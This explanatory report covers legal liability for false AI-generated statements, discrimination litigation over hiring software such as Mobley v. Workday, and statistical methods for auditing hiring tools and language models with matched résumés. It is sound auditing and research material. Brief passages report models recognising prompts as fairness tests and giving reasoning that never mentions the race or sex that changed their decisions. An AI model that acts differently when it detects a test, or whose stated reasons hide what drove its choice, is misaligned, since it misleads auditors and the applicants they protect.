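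The false statements appeared when users searched for one of the publishers and the word "scam", a search that Google's autocomplete suggested. The overview answered "Yes" and described dubious business practices. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), one of the overview's sources was a law firm's warning about a different company. The publishers sent a cease-and-desist letter, but Google did not correct the information, according to ASIS International (2026), an association of security professionals.

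Google argued that it was not responsible for the statements. Search engines have some legal protection for ordinary results because these link to pages that other people wrote. But the court treated the overviews as Google's own "independent, new, and substantive statements", which only Google could correct. This reasoning fits the facts well. The pages in the search results did not accuse the publishers of anything, so an order against the people who wrote them would have achieved nothing.

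According to PC Gamer, Google also argued that most users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court answered that a reader's ability to check a statement does not normally free its author from liability. This is almost the opposite of Cason's approach, but the facts also differed. Riehl had the real document in front of him, while a customer looking up a publisher had only Google's summary and links that did not support it.

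If Google repeats a prohibited statement, it faces a fine of up to €250,000 under German law, paid to the state rather than the publishers. A single fine is trivial for Google, but a system that keeps producing the same statement could incur many.

MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reported on 15 June that Google was contesting the ruling. An appeal goes to the Higher Regional Court in Munich. Germany's highest civil court does not hear appeals about interim injunctions, so it could rule on who authored an AI Overview only in a full lawsuit.

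### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act might protect an American company from this liability. The 1996 law prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a customer posts on Facebook that a plumber is a thief, the plumber can sue the customer but not Facebook. The protection does not cover information that the service helped to create or develop.

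Companies can cite *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), in which a man sued because a Google search result showed the words "indecency with a child" beside his name. The words came from an unrelated case listed next to his in a collection of court decisions. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google because another website had supplied the text and Google had only shortened it automatically. By the same reasoning, a company could argue that an AI Overview is a more advanced way of shortening other people's pages.

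The analogy works well when an overview copies a defamatory sentence from a newspaper, but it is much weaker when no source contains the sentence. Nobody else wrote that Minnesota's attorney general had sued Wolf River Electric, so it is hard to identify another party who provided that information. A company has a better claim to protection when the user supplies the accusation, for example by asking a chatbot to correct the grammar in a letter that calls a neighbour a thief.

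The rulings in Walters's and Starbuck's cases do not settle the matter. Cason did not rely on Section 230 in Walters's case, and Google did not raise it in its motion against Starbuck, whose three arguments concerned publication, actual malice and damages. Google assumed, for that motion only, that an AI output can be defamatory.

The closest recent ruling, *Bouck*, concerns advertising. The judge refused to dismiss claims based on the theory that a platform can become a "creator" of unlawful content through its generative AI tools, according to the law firm Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026). Katten notes that the decision does not bind other courts and that appeal courts may never adopt it. The ruling's reasoning would apply even more strongly to an AI Overview, because no advertiser helps write the text.

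### The best case for each side

Companies have their strongest argument against liability when nobody has reported the error. No employee wrote or saw the sentence, the user chose the question, and the company had warned that answers could be wrong. The user may also have pushed the model to make the accusation, as Google says Starbuck did to obtain the "admissions". If a company had to pay for every such error, it might stop answering questions about people, and users would also lose true warnings about them.

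*Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), an article from the think tank American Enterprise Institute, argues that Cason's ruling rewards developers for warning users and reducing errors, and pushes journalists to verify an output before they print it. That makes sense when the output reaches the public through a journalist, but it does little for someone whose customers read the false statement directly and take their business elsewhere.

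Claimants can answer that the company trained the model, decided to show its text to the public and is the only party that can change it. They can also point to scale. If a service answers 100 million questions about people each month and one answer in a million contains a false accusation, it makes 100 false accusations a month. Most appear on screens that the victims will never see, whereas people whom a newspaper falsely accuses can usually read the article. The lack of intent is a fair reason not to call the company a liar, but a private claimant only has to prove carelessness, and a company that knows its approximate error rate can estimate the harm in advance.

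A company's position weakens considerably after a specific complaint, because it can no longer say that nobody knew. It can still argue that it could not have prevented the next false answer. Google argued that Starbuck should have explained how the company could have fixed the problem, but Adams found no rule that required him to do so at this stage. Whether the company could have prevented the answer will come up again when there is evidence to consider, since filters can miss new wordings. A company that blocked the claim, tested other wordings and still missed one would have a good defence against actual malice, but a company that received the letter and did nothing would be much harder to defend.

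## Auditing a hiring tool from its decision records

A person falsely accused by a chatbot can at least show a judge what it wrote, but a rejected applicant usually has only a short email, which looks the same whether or not the software was fair. The records needed to compare applicants are in the employer's or the vendor's database.

### Counting who passed

Employers usually fill a job in several steps. Applicants answer questions about licences or work permits, the software grades those who remain, a recruiter opens some of the applications, and a manager interviews a few people. The auditor should count who passed and failed at the step the software controls, because final hiring figures can hide bias there if managers make up for it later. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the US Supreme Court held that a fair final result does not excuse a discriminatory test at an earlier step.

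| Record for each application | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Vacancy and date | To compare people who competed for the same job |
| Features switched on, and their version | To leave out applications the software never assessed |
| Score or grade, with the time | To see what the software produced and when |
| The recruiter's actions | To see whether the grade affected the decision |
| The applicant's age, sex, race or disability | To compare groups |
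| The employer's minimum requirements | To see who met them |

The auditor also has to decide which grades count as passing. Suppose a tool grades 20% of younger applicants "strong" and another 30% "good", while older applicants get 10% and 35%. If recruiters open only the "strong" applications, the impact ratio is 10/20, or 0.5. If they also open the "good" ones, it is 45/50, or 0.9. The auditor should base the cut-off on the log of which applications recruiters opened. Otherwise, the auditor could pick whichever cut-off gives the result they want.

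The calculation is simple when the tool has a clear pass mark. If it passes 300 of 1,000 white applicants and 80 of 400 Black applicants, the selection rates are 30% and 20%, and the impact ratio is 0.67 (20% divided by 30%). That is below 0.8, the threshold in the *four-fifths guideline*, which US agencies adopted in 1978 as a rough test for adverse impact. If Black applicants had passed at the same rate as white applicants, 120 would have passed instead of 80.

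### Whether chance could explain the gap

Even a fair tool will pass slightly different shares of two groups. The usual test divides the gap between the rates by the gap that chance would typically produce:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

*p₁* and *p₂* are the two groups' selection rates, *n₁* and *n₂* are their numbers of applicants, and *p* is the selection rate for all applicants. In the example, *p* is 380/1,400, or 27.1%. The denominator is 0.026, so *z* is 0.10/0.026, or about 3.8. If the tool treated both groups alike, a gap this large in either direction would appear about once in 7,000 audits. Statisticians usually treat a *z* above 1.96 as significant, and the Supreme Court has referred to "two or three standard deviations".

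Now suppose a small employer passes 6 of 20 white applicants and 4 of 20 Black applicants. The rates and the ratio are the same as before, but *z* is only about 0.7, and chance would produce a gap at least this large nearly half the time. (An exact test, which is better with so few people, gives about 72%.) These records are compatible with a true ratio anywhere from about 0.2 to 2.0, so they do not show that the tool is fair, and the employer should keep collecting data.

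Very large samples cause the opposite problem. If a tool passes 30% of 100,000 applicants in one group and 29% of 100,000 in another, *z* is about 4.9 but the ratio is 0.97. Chance is a poor explanation for the gap, but the gap is small. An audit should therefore report the ratio, the test and the number of people affected.

The formula assumes that each application is an independent trial. When someone sends the same résumé to 100 employers, the same strengths and weaknesses affect every result, so the 100 results contain much less information than results from 100 different people. An auditor can allow for this by grouping each person's applications.

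Combining results from different jobs can create a gap between groups or hide one. Suppose a call centre passes half of all applicants and a bank passes a tenth, and neither treats older applicants differently. If 800 of 1,000 younger applicants apply to the call centre, 800 of 1,000 older ones apply to the bank, and the rest of each group apply to the other employer, the combined pass rates are 42% for younger applicants and 18% for older ones, a ratio of 0.43. If instead one employer passes 40% of men and 20% of women and another does the reverse, the combined rates can come out equal. A trade press article, Sellers (2026), *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, cites Stanford research which found that a tool can pass an audit of its overall figures and still systematically screen out particular groups. The remedy is to compare applicants within each vacancy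 and then combine the differences, for example with a Mantel–Haenszel test.

### Whether the criterion is justified

A significant gap can still be lawful. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race and sex, an employer can defend a criterion by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The applicant can still win by pointing to another method that would serve the employer equally well and affect the group less, if the employer refuses to adopt it. Under the age law, the employer can defend a criterion by showing that it is a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier to prove.

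An auditor can test whether a score is related to the job by comparing it with later performance, such as supervisors' ratings after a year. But the employer has ratings only for the people it hired. If the tool rejected nearly everyone with a career gap, the auditor will have few ratings from which to judge whether the gap mattered. An employer can learn more by interviewing a random sample of the applicants to whom the tool gave low scores.

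An auditor can look for a less discriminatory alternative by recalculating the results without one criterion. Suppose that dropping a penalty for career gaps raises the number of applicants who pass in the earlier example to 310 of 1,000 white applicants and 104 of 400 Black applicants. The pass rates are now 31% and 26%, their ratio is 0.84 and *z* is about 1.9. If people hired without the penalty perform as well as those hired with it, the employer would struggle to justify the penalty.

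### Who Derek Mobley could sue

Derek Mobley sued Workday in February 2023, but did not sue the employers that had rejected him. He is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. His résumé lists a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and his graduation year, 1995. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) summarizes his allegations. He applied for a job at Hewlett Packard whose requirements matched the contract work he was already doing there, and the company rejected him a month later. He applied to Unum, an insurer, at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected by 1:50 a.m. Some employers also required him to take personality tests, on which he says people with depression or anxiety tend to do worse.

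Federal discrimination law covers employers, their agents and employment agencies. Workday argued that, as a software vendor, it was none of these. On 12 July 2024 Judge Lin agreed that it was not an employment agency, because such agencies find candidates for employers and Mobley had found the vacancies himself. But the statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agent, and she held that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants. According to *Workday AI Bias Suit Suggests Hiring Lessons for Employers*, the EEOC had also argued, in its brief supporting Mobley, that a vendor is an agent if the employer has given it significant authority to act on the employer's behalf.

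Lin contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet. An employer that sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and drops everyone over forty makes the decision itself, so the spreadsheet company is not its agent. Workday's tools, as Mobley describes them, recommend some applicants and reject others.

At the hearing, Judge Lin also asked about a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer could be sued for intentional discrimination only if it knew about the design. Lin concluded that, without liability for agents, it seemed nobody would be liable. This is a good argument for covering vendors in principle, but it doesn't establish how much Workday's customers actually delegated. According to Workday, a court could judge that only one job at a time.

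The same order dismissed the claims that Workday intended to discriminate by race or age, because knowing about an effect is not the same as intending it. The disparate impact claims for race, age and disability went ahead.

### What a hundred rejections can prove

Lin let those claims proceed largely because employers in many industries had rejected Mobley more than 100 times and the common factor was Workday. She compared this to a single employer rejecting 100 qualified applicants like him.

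Mobley's record of rejections was enough to start a lawsuit, but it is weak statistical evidence. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reported testimony, cited by the plaintiffs, that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday Recruiting in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or roughly one offer for every 13 applications. If each application had those odds independently, about one person in 2,700 would get no offers from 100 applications. If the chance were only 2% each time, because the jobs were popular or the résumé was a poor match, about 13% of people would get none. Mobley's record could therefore reflect discrimination or ordinary bad odds, and only a comparison with similar applicants can show which.

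The rejection at 1:50 a.m. is good evidence that no recruiter read the application at that hour. It is weaker evidence that an AI made the decision, because a fixed rule written by the employer, such as a required licence, can reject someone just as quickly. The difference matters legally, since Lin later wrote that anyone the software screened only on criteria the employer had chosen would not belong in the age claim.

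### The age collective and the class motion

On 16 May 2025 Lin let the age claim proceed as a *collective action*, in which people must sign up to take part. It covers applicants aged forty or over who, since 24 September 2020, applied through Workday and "were denied employment recommendations". The US District Court for the Northern District of California defined that phrase to mean that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application and the result was something other than a recommendation to hire. Either the employer must also have received that result or Workday must have rejected the applicant automatically.

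Workday objected that some plaintiffs were unqualified for some of the jobs, and that some had received interviews or offers. Lin answered that the alleged injury was having to compete on unequal terms, which does not depend on whether the person would have got the job. Qualifications may still affect who can claim money.

Workday also objected to the size of the group, since employers had used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period. Lin replied that if discrimination was widespread, that was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case. Wiggins Childs' *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), a press release from Mobley's lawyers, lists 7 March 2026 as the deadline for applicants to join. More than 15,000 joined, which indicates interest in the case rather than how many people the software harmed.

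In March 2026 Workday argued that the age law did not protect job applicants, because Congress had tried and failed to amend it to include them. Lin disagreed, HR Dive reported. But federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have ruled that applicants cannot bring disparate impact claims under that law, so a higher court could end this part of the case without anyone examining the software.

Three months later she let plaintiffs from other states sue under California law because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman and colleagues explain that she dismissed one plaintiff's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the plaintiff had not asked for permission to add it. The dismissal is therefore not evidence of how the software treats Asian American applicants.

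On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify a *class action*, which can include people who never signed up. The proposed classes cover race, sex, age and disability. The request concerns three features: Candidate Skills Match; Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits a vacancy; and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters to reconsider.

Workday replied on 10 November with two filings, one opposing the class and one asking Lin to dissolve the age collective. If she denies the class and dissolves the collective, the people who joined would have to sue individually, which few could afford over one rejected job application. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

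Workday denies that its tools discriminate. "Our technology looks only at job qualifications", it said in a statement quoted in Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), and it says it tests its products rigorously for harm to protected groups. The statement about qualifications would be a good answer to a claim of intentional discrimination, but a weaker one to a disparate impact claim, which concerns unequal results. No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

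### What the Workday records lack

After more than three years of litigation, the case still lacks several of the records an audit would need. According to Workday's filings, as Bot Mutiny summarises them, the data the plaintiffs obtained contains no ages, so their expert did not analyse age and declined to give an opinion on causation. Without ages, nobody can calculate a selection rate for people over forty, so the plaintiffs have no impact ratio to support the collective's central claim.

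An auditor could estimate ages from graduation years, as Lin suggested in 2025. Assuming graduation at the usual age of 22, someone who graduated in 2010 is now about 38. But someone who graduated that year at 35 is now about 51, and the estimate would place them in the younger group. Random errors like this tend to make a real gap look smaller. Missing dates are a worse problem, because older applicants have a reason to leave them out. Workday says that some of the plaintiffs did omit signs of their age.

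Workday says the case also lacks proof that the AI assessed most of the people who joined. In 2025 the company told Lin that it could see which customers had switched on AI features and, with a customer's consent, look up the grade that Candidate Skills Match gave an applicant. Its contracts also allow it to open applicants' data under a court order. The missing proof may therefore be in records that the applicants can't yet see, if those records still exist. If employers or Workday have deleted them, many applicants may never find out whether the software graded them.

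In their declarations, the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged Workday feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Workday presents this as a sign that its AI made no difference. But the plaintiffs sued because they were rejected, so they would report rejections from both groups of employers even if the software had halved older applicants' chances. It would be more useful to compare the selection rates of older and younger applicants at the same employer before and after it switched a feature on.

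### An explicit age cutoff and a claim to see the score

The EEOC's case against iTutorGroup, which hired tutors in the United States to teach students in China online, required much less analysis. The agency alleged that the company had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and that the software had rejected more than 200 qualified applicants because of their age. One applicant discovered the rule by submitting two applications that differed only in birth date and getting an interview only with the later date. In August 2023 iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle the case, without admitting wrongdoing.

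A cutoff like this would appear in decision records as a selection rate that falls to zero at a particular age. The agency could allege intentional discrimination because someone had written age into the rule. Mobley alleges that a model learned from other information to disadvantage people, which might appear only as a modest difference in selection rates across thousands of applications. The iTutorGroup settlement is therefore a poor precedent for his case, although journalists often mention the two together.

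*Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in California in January 2026 against another vendor of screening software, concerns access to the records. According to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), the plaintiffs allege that the company creates profiles and scores of applicants without adequate disclosure. They rely on consumer-reporting law, which also governs credit reports and background checks, and which gives people a right to see a report about them and dispute errors in it.

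The Eightfold plaintiffs do not need the statistics that Mobley needs, because they do not have to prove a disparity between groups. If they win, applicants could find out whether a tool scored them, which is one of the facts missing from the Workday case. According to Insurance Journal, there have been few lawsuits over hiring software, partly because applicants often do not know that an employer used it. Eightfold could still win by arguing that a match between a résumé and a vacancy is not a consumer report.

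### New York City's audit law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use an automated tool to screen candidates to have an independent auditor test it every year, to publish a summary of the results, and to tell candidates about the tool in advance. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median and divides each share by the highest one.

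New York's law requires audits to cover sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability, so even a full set of audits would contain no figures for the age discrimination claim against Workday. The law also sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although anyone suing under another law could use that figure as evidence. Auditors may combine data from several employers, but opposite disparities at different employers may then cancel out.

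In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. The students found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if its output outweighs every other factor or replaces human judgment, and each employer decides whether its own tool qualifies. An outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer uses no such tool, believes its tool is exempt, or is ignoring the law.

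In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". The city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They also made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, which failed to route most of them to the department, so the low number of complaints the department received was poor evidence that employers were complying.

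An employer can owe up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. If the city applied these penalties, using one tool unlawfully every day for a year could cost an employer up to $546,500. Mills reports that the department has agreed to carry out most of the comptroller's recommendations.

### The rules in late 2026

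Discrimination law applies to hiring software in all of these places. They differ in what employers have to test, keep or disclose.

| Place | Position in late 2026 | What an applicant or auditor can get |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | The AI Act classes recruitment tools as high-risk. Lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the main duties from August 2026 to December 2027. | Data protection law already gives access to personal data and limits fully automated decisions |
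| US federal | No hiring law specific to AI. Civil rights statutes apply, but agencies are under orders to drop disparate impact enforcement. | Records that a court orders a company to hand over |
| California | Civil rights rules on automated hiring since October 2025. Further privacy duties start in January 2027. | Employers must keep decision data for four years |
| Illinois | A ban since January 2026 on AI use that has a discriminatory effect in employment | Notice that the employer uses AI |
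| Colorado | A law signed in May 2026 replaced the state's 2024 AI Act | Notices and explanations, expected from January 2027 |
| Connecticut | Since October 2026, using an automated tool is no defence to a discrimination claim | Details of the tool and its data from October 2027 |

The April 2025 order changed what federal agencies do, but not the statutes. The EEOC also removed its guidance on AI and hiring from its website in 2025, but Lin's rulings rest on the wording of the statutes. The practical loss is investigative power, because the EEOC can demand records from an employer before anyone sues, whereas private plaintiffs usually must survive a motion to dismiss before they can get them.

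Colorado's new law appears to rely mainly on notices, explanations and human review. The 2024 act it replaced would have required developers and employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Employers who prepared for the earlier act may therefore need to do less testing than they had planned. Mills attributes the reasonable-care duty to the new law as well, but this appears to be a misreading.

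Mills calls Connecticut's rule on employer liability the strictest of any state. It is clearer than other laws but may change little, since federal law already holds employers responsible for decisions they delegate. The state's human rights commission may consider whether an employer tested its tool for bias, but testing does not guarantee protection. The rule covers tools whose output is a "substantial factor" in a decision, meaning it "meaningfully alters" the outcome. To prove the tool did so, an applicant would need a record of the tool's grade and of what the recruiter did with it.

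*Mobley* remains the most important American test for vendors. Both it and the Eightfold case target vendors, and neither has produced a judgment on the merits, although Mills writes that they "confirm" employers' liability for the results of their hiring methods. An employer buying a screening tool can avoid part of the uncertainty by contractually requiring the vendor to log every score with its date and model version, keep the logs for at least four years, and release them to an auditor. The employer would then satisfy California's rule almost everywhere it hires, and a rejected applicant's claim would not depend on whether the data survived.

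## Testing a hiring model with matched résumés

An outsider who cannot get an employer's records can still test the software. A matched-résumé test makes thousands of comparisons like the one that exposed iTutorGroup's age limit, but it usually changes the applicant's name to suggest a different race or sex, rather than changing the birth date.

Economists developed matched-résumé tests to study human employers. In an experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job adverts in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Those with typically white names got 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names. The same test is much cheaper to run on a language model, which can read thousands of résumés in a few hours.

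### Building the test

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models on about 6,000 real US adverts for entry-level jobs. They wrote four pairs of candidates for each advert. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Each model played a hiring manager, considered one candidate at a time, and answered "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview.

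Only the pairs in which the two candidates get different answers reveal a gap. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave different answers in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs. It accepted only the white candidate in 953 of them and only the Black candidate in 443. The gap in interview rates is therefore (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. If names made no difference, the 1,396 pairs should split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split:

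χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

With *b* = 953 and *c* = 443, the result is about 186. Anything above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level.

A small test could easily miss such a gap. If 6% of pairs get different answers, an auditor needs about 1,200 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of two percentage points, and about 4,700 pairs for a gap of one point. Pairs that share an advert are not fully independent, so Gao and colleagues also calculated the uncertainty by resampling whole adverts.

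The auditor should give the model each résumé several times, because its answers can vary even when its "temperature", the setting that controls randomness, is zero. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of four models, used 20 runs per résumé for this reason. Repeating runs is not a substitute for testing more résumés.

Each group's names must also appear equally often on strong and weak applications. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) describe getting this wrong in a side experiment with reworded instructions. Applications with Black names scored 3.01 out of 5 on average, and those with white names scored 3.43. But the method of assigning names had put Black names on weaker applications, which had also scored about 0.43 points lower under the original instructions. When the researchers compared the same applications under both sets of instructions, the effect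 of the new wording was only 0.01 points.

An auditor who finds no gap should check that the test could have found one. To do this, Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial gaps in some of their data. They measured a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish a gap of 0.10 from zero.

### What a name signals

A name can also suggest a person's social class, education, citizenship or age. If a model gives lower scores to résumés with a certain name, any of these could be the reason. The harm to the applicant is the same whatever the reason, but a developer who assumes race is the cause may try the wrong remedy.

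Using many names reduces the risk that a few unusual ones determine the result. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) used 320 first names, 40 for each sex in each of four racial groups. Men and women of the same race had the same surname, so surnames could not explain a difference between the sexes.

Comparing groups with each other is also safer than comparing them with a résumé that has no name. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), one Gemini model gave an underqualified résumé a lower score when it had a Black, Hispanic or white name than when it had none. A test that compared only Black names with the nameless version would have made this shared penalty look like racial bias.

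Real applications contain more signals than a name. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) added titles, pronouns, memberships and descriptive phrases to 2,484 résumés. A male version might describe the applicant as "decisive" and the female version as "empathetic". These résumés are more realistic, because people describe men and women differently, but the two versions no longer make the same claims about the applicant. The researchers therefore needed a second experiment to separate the effect of the wording from that of the name, title and pronouns.

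### Scoring one résumé or ranking several

In the simplest task, the model scores each résumé separately. Models tend to give round numbers, so many candidates tie, and a small difference in average scores matters only if it moves people across the employer's cutoff. Researchers often divide the difference by the spread of the scores, which can make a small difference look large. If nearly every résumé scores about 85 and the standard deviation is 0.5, a gap of 0.4 points gives a Cohen's *d* of 0.8, conventionally considered large. But if the cutoff is 80, the gap may not keep anyone from getting an interview. Testers should also report how many people in each group pass the cutoff.

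Ranking several candidates is closer to how a recruiter draws up a shortlist, but the order of candidates in the prompt can affect the result. In Vohra and Ravikiran's test, the candidate listed first out of four gained 0.11 of a rank on average, which was as large as or larger than any effect of race or sex they measured. Rotating the candidates so that each group appears equally often in each position corrects for this.

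Ranking identical résumés may also fail to detect racial bias. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave five recent models four copies of one application under names from different racial groups, the models ranked the copies equal every time. They did the same when the copies differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties are weak evidence about how the models treat race. When the researchers later showed the models the prompt and asked what it was for, 89% of the answers described a test of fairness or bias. Using four applications of different quality and rotating the names among them cut that share to 2%. The researchers based their conclusions about ranking on this second test.

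### The first large tests

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three *embedding models*, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a computer can measure how similar two texts are. The researchers put different names on 554 résumés, compared them with 571 job descriptions, and selected the 10% of résumés closest to each description. They tested each model separately in each of nine occupations.

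*Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (2025), a summary published by the Brookings Institution, reports that men's names did better in 14 of the 27 tests and women's in three. White names did better in about 85% of the tests for race and Black names in about 9%. White men's names did better than Black men's in every test. These are percentages of tests, so they do not mean the models selected white applicants 85% more often.

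Part of the racial gap may come from how common the names are. To reflect the US population, the researchers chose white names that appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black names in a large collection of text, and they found that a name's frequency affected selection. This helps identify the cause of the gap, but it doesn't reduce the harm to applicants with rare names.

*Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found a different pattern in GPT-3.5. The researchers created about 361,000 fictitious résumés for 20 entry-level jobs and randomly assigned names, experience, education and skills. GPT-3.5 scored each résumé from 0 to 100. The researchers then compared other groups' scores with those of white men, adjusting for the remaining differences between résumés.

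| Group | Score compared with white men | Chance of scoring at least 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.38 points | +1.7 percentage points |
| White women | +0.22 points | +1.4 percentage points |
| Black men | −0.30 points | −1.4 percentage points |

About 35% of all candidates scored 80 or more. If white men passed at that rate, Black men would pass at 33.6%, an impact ratio of 0.96. An employer's audit might miss such a gap, but the gap could affect many people if thousands of employers used the model. The researchers later tested four more models. Their VoxDev summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), reports that all five models favoured women and most put Black men below white men.

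These tests gave the models little information about the employer. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that such details can have a large effect. With a short prompt that warned against discrimination, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash treated Black and white candidates almost equally. When the researchers added Meta's name and location and a description of its culture from its careers page, the models accepted Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than white ones. For the smaller Mistral Small 24B, the gap grew from 2 points to 11.

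The gap disappeared in the three commercial models when they reasoned before deciding, but it returned when they were told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under that instruction, so the researchers had to replace it with an older version. A model that rejects everyone shows no gap, so a useful test needs candidates close enough to the cutoff for a name to change the decision.

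Any gaps that appeared favoured Black and female candidates. Removing phrases such as "people from all backgrounds" from Meta's description of its culture made little difference. The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the researchers changed the candidate's apparent race or sex, but its reasoning never mentioned either.

Karvonen and Marks also removed the names and added membership of a college's alumni network. The models they tested this way favoured graduates of Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over graduates of Georgetown and Emory. Derek Mobley's degree from Morehouse might therefore have helped him with these models, though the result is not evidence about Workday's tools. It shows that a model can still infer race from other details after names are deleted from applications.

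### Tests published in 2026

In the study by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only one of the 14 models that significantly favoured white candidates. Its gap was 2.1 points, compared with 1.6 points among recruiters at 108 large US companies in an earlier field experiment. The other 13 models all dated from 2024 or later. Nine of them significantly favoured Black candidates, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine results would lose significance after a correction for the number of models tested.

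The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while 10 of the 12 later models tested for sex favoured women by 0.2 to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex.

Vohra and Ravikiran's September study covered five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They combined 12 job applications with 40 names and also tested loan applications and medical cases. None of the 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction. In hiring, Black candidates scored 0.047 points higher than white ones on a five-point scale, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.092. The difference in shortlisting rates was 0.2 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero.

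This is good evidence that names have little effect on these models when the prompt is short. It is much weaker evidence about prompts that describe the employer, because the models Karvonen and Marks tested also looked fair until the prompt included such details. The twelve synthetic applications also cover only a narrow range of the jobs and careers that a real tool has to assess.

Keita and colleagues asked models to estimate a salary from male and female versions of a résumé. In November they reported that GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and models from DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral all gave men higher estimates, by 1.0% to 2.8% on average. When GPT-4o mini was told to act as an ordinary recruiter, the gap was $899.

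Much of the gap came from the descriptive phrases. In the second experiment, which used 300 résumés and four of the models, the typically male phrases raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role. A male name, title and pronouns raised it significantly in four of the eight, and in those cases explained between a third and three-fifths of the gap. The study is evidence that models respond to both wording and sex, but its headline figures overstate the effect of sex alone.

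### Why the results point in different directions

| Study | Models | Task | Candidates who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | Three embedding models | Match résumés to adverts | White, and more often male |
| An and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Score from 0 to 100 | Women, with Black men lowest |
| Karvonen and Marks | Chat models from 2024 and 2025 | Accept or reject, with details of the employer | Black and female |
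| Gao and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Accept or reject | White and male |
| Gao and colleagues | 13 later models | Accept or reject | Black and female, or no clear difference |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Five recent models | Rate, accept or reject, rank | No clear difference |
| Keita and colleagues | GPT-3.5 and four others | Estimate a salary | Men |

The type of model may explain the gap. An embedding model compares texts and does not write a judgment, so training a chatbot to answer fairly may have little effect on it. This fits Wilson and Caliskan's results, but none of the other studies ran embedding and chat models on the same résumés. The difference in name frequency could also explain part of the gap.

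Safety training is another possible cause. Developers train chat models to avoid prejudiced answers, and this may make them overcorrect. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* that this is why the models they tested slightly favoured women and non-white candidates. OpenAI's models in Gao and colleagues' test also fit this explanation. They favoured white candidates in 2023 and Black candidates in 2024, and showed no clear gap in 2026.

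But the claim about older models is based only on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured men, while An and colleagues found that it favoured women. The two teams used different tasks and résumés, and may have used different versions of the model. A better test would give the same résumés to one model before and after its safety training.

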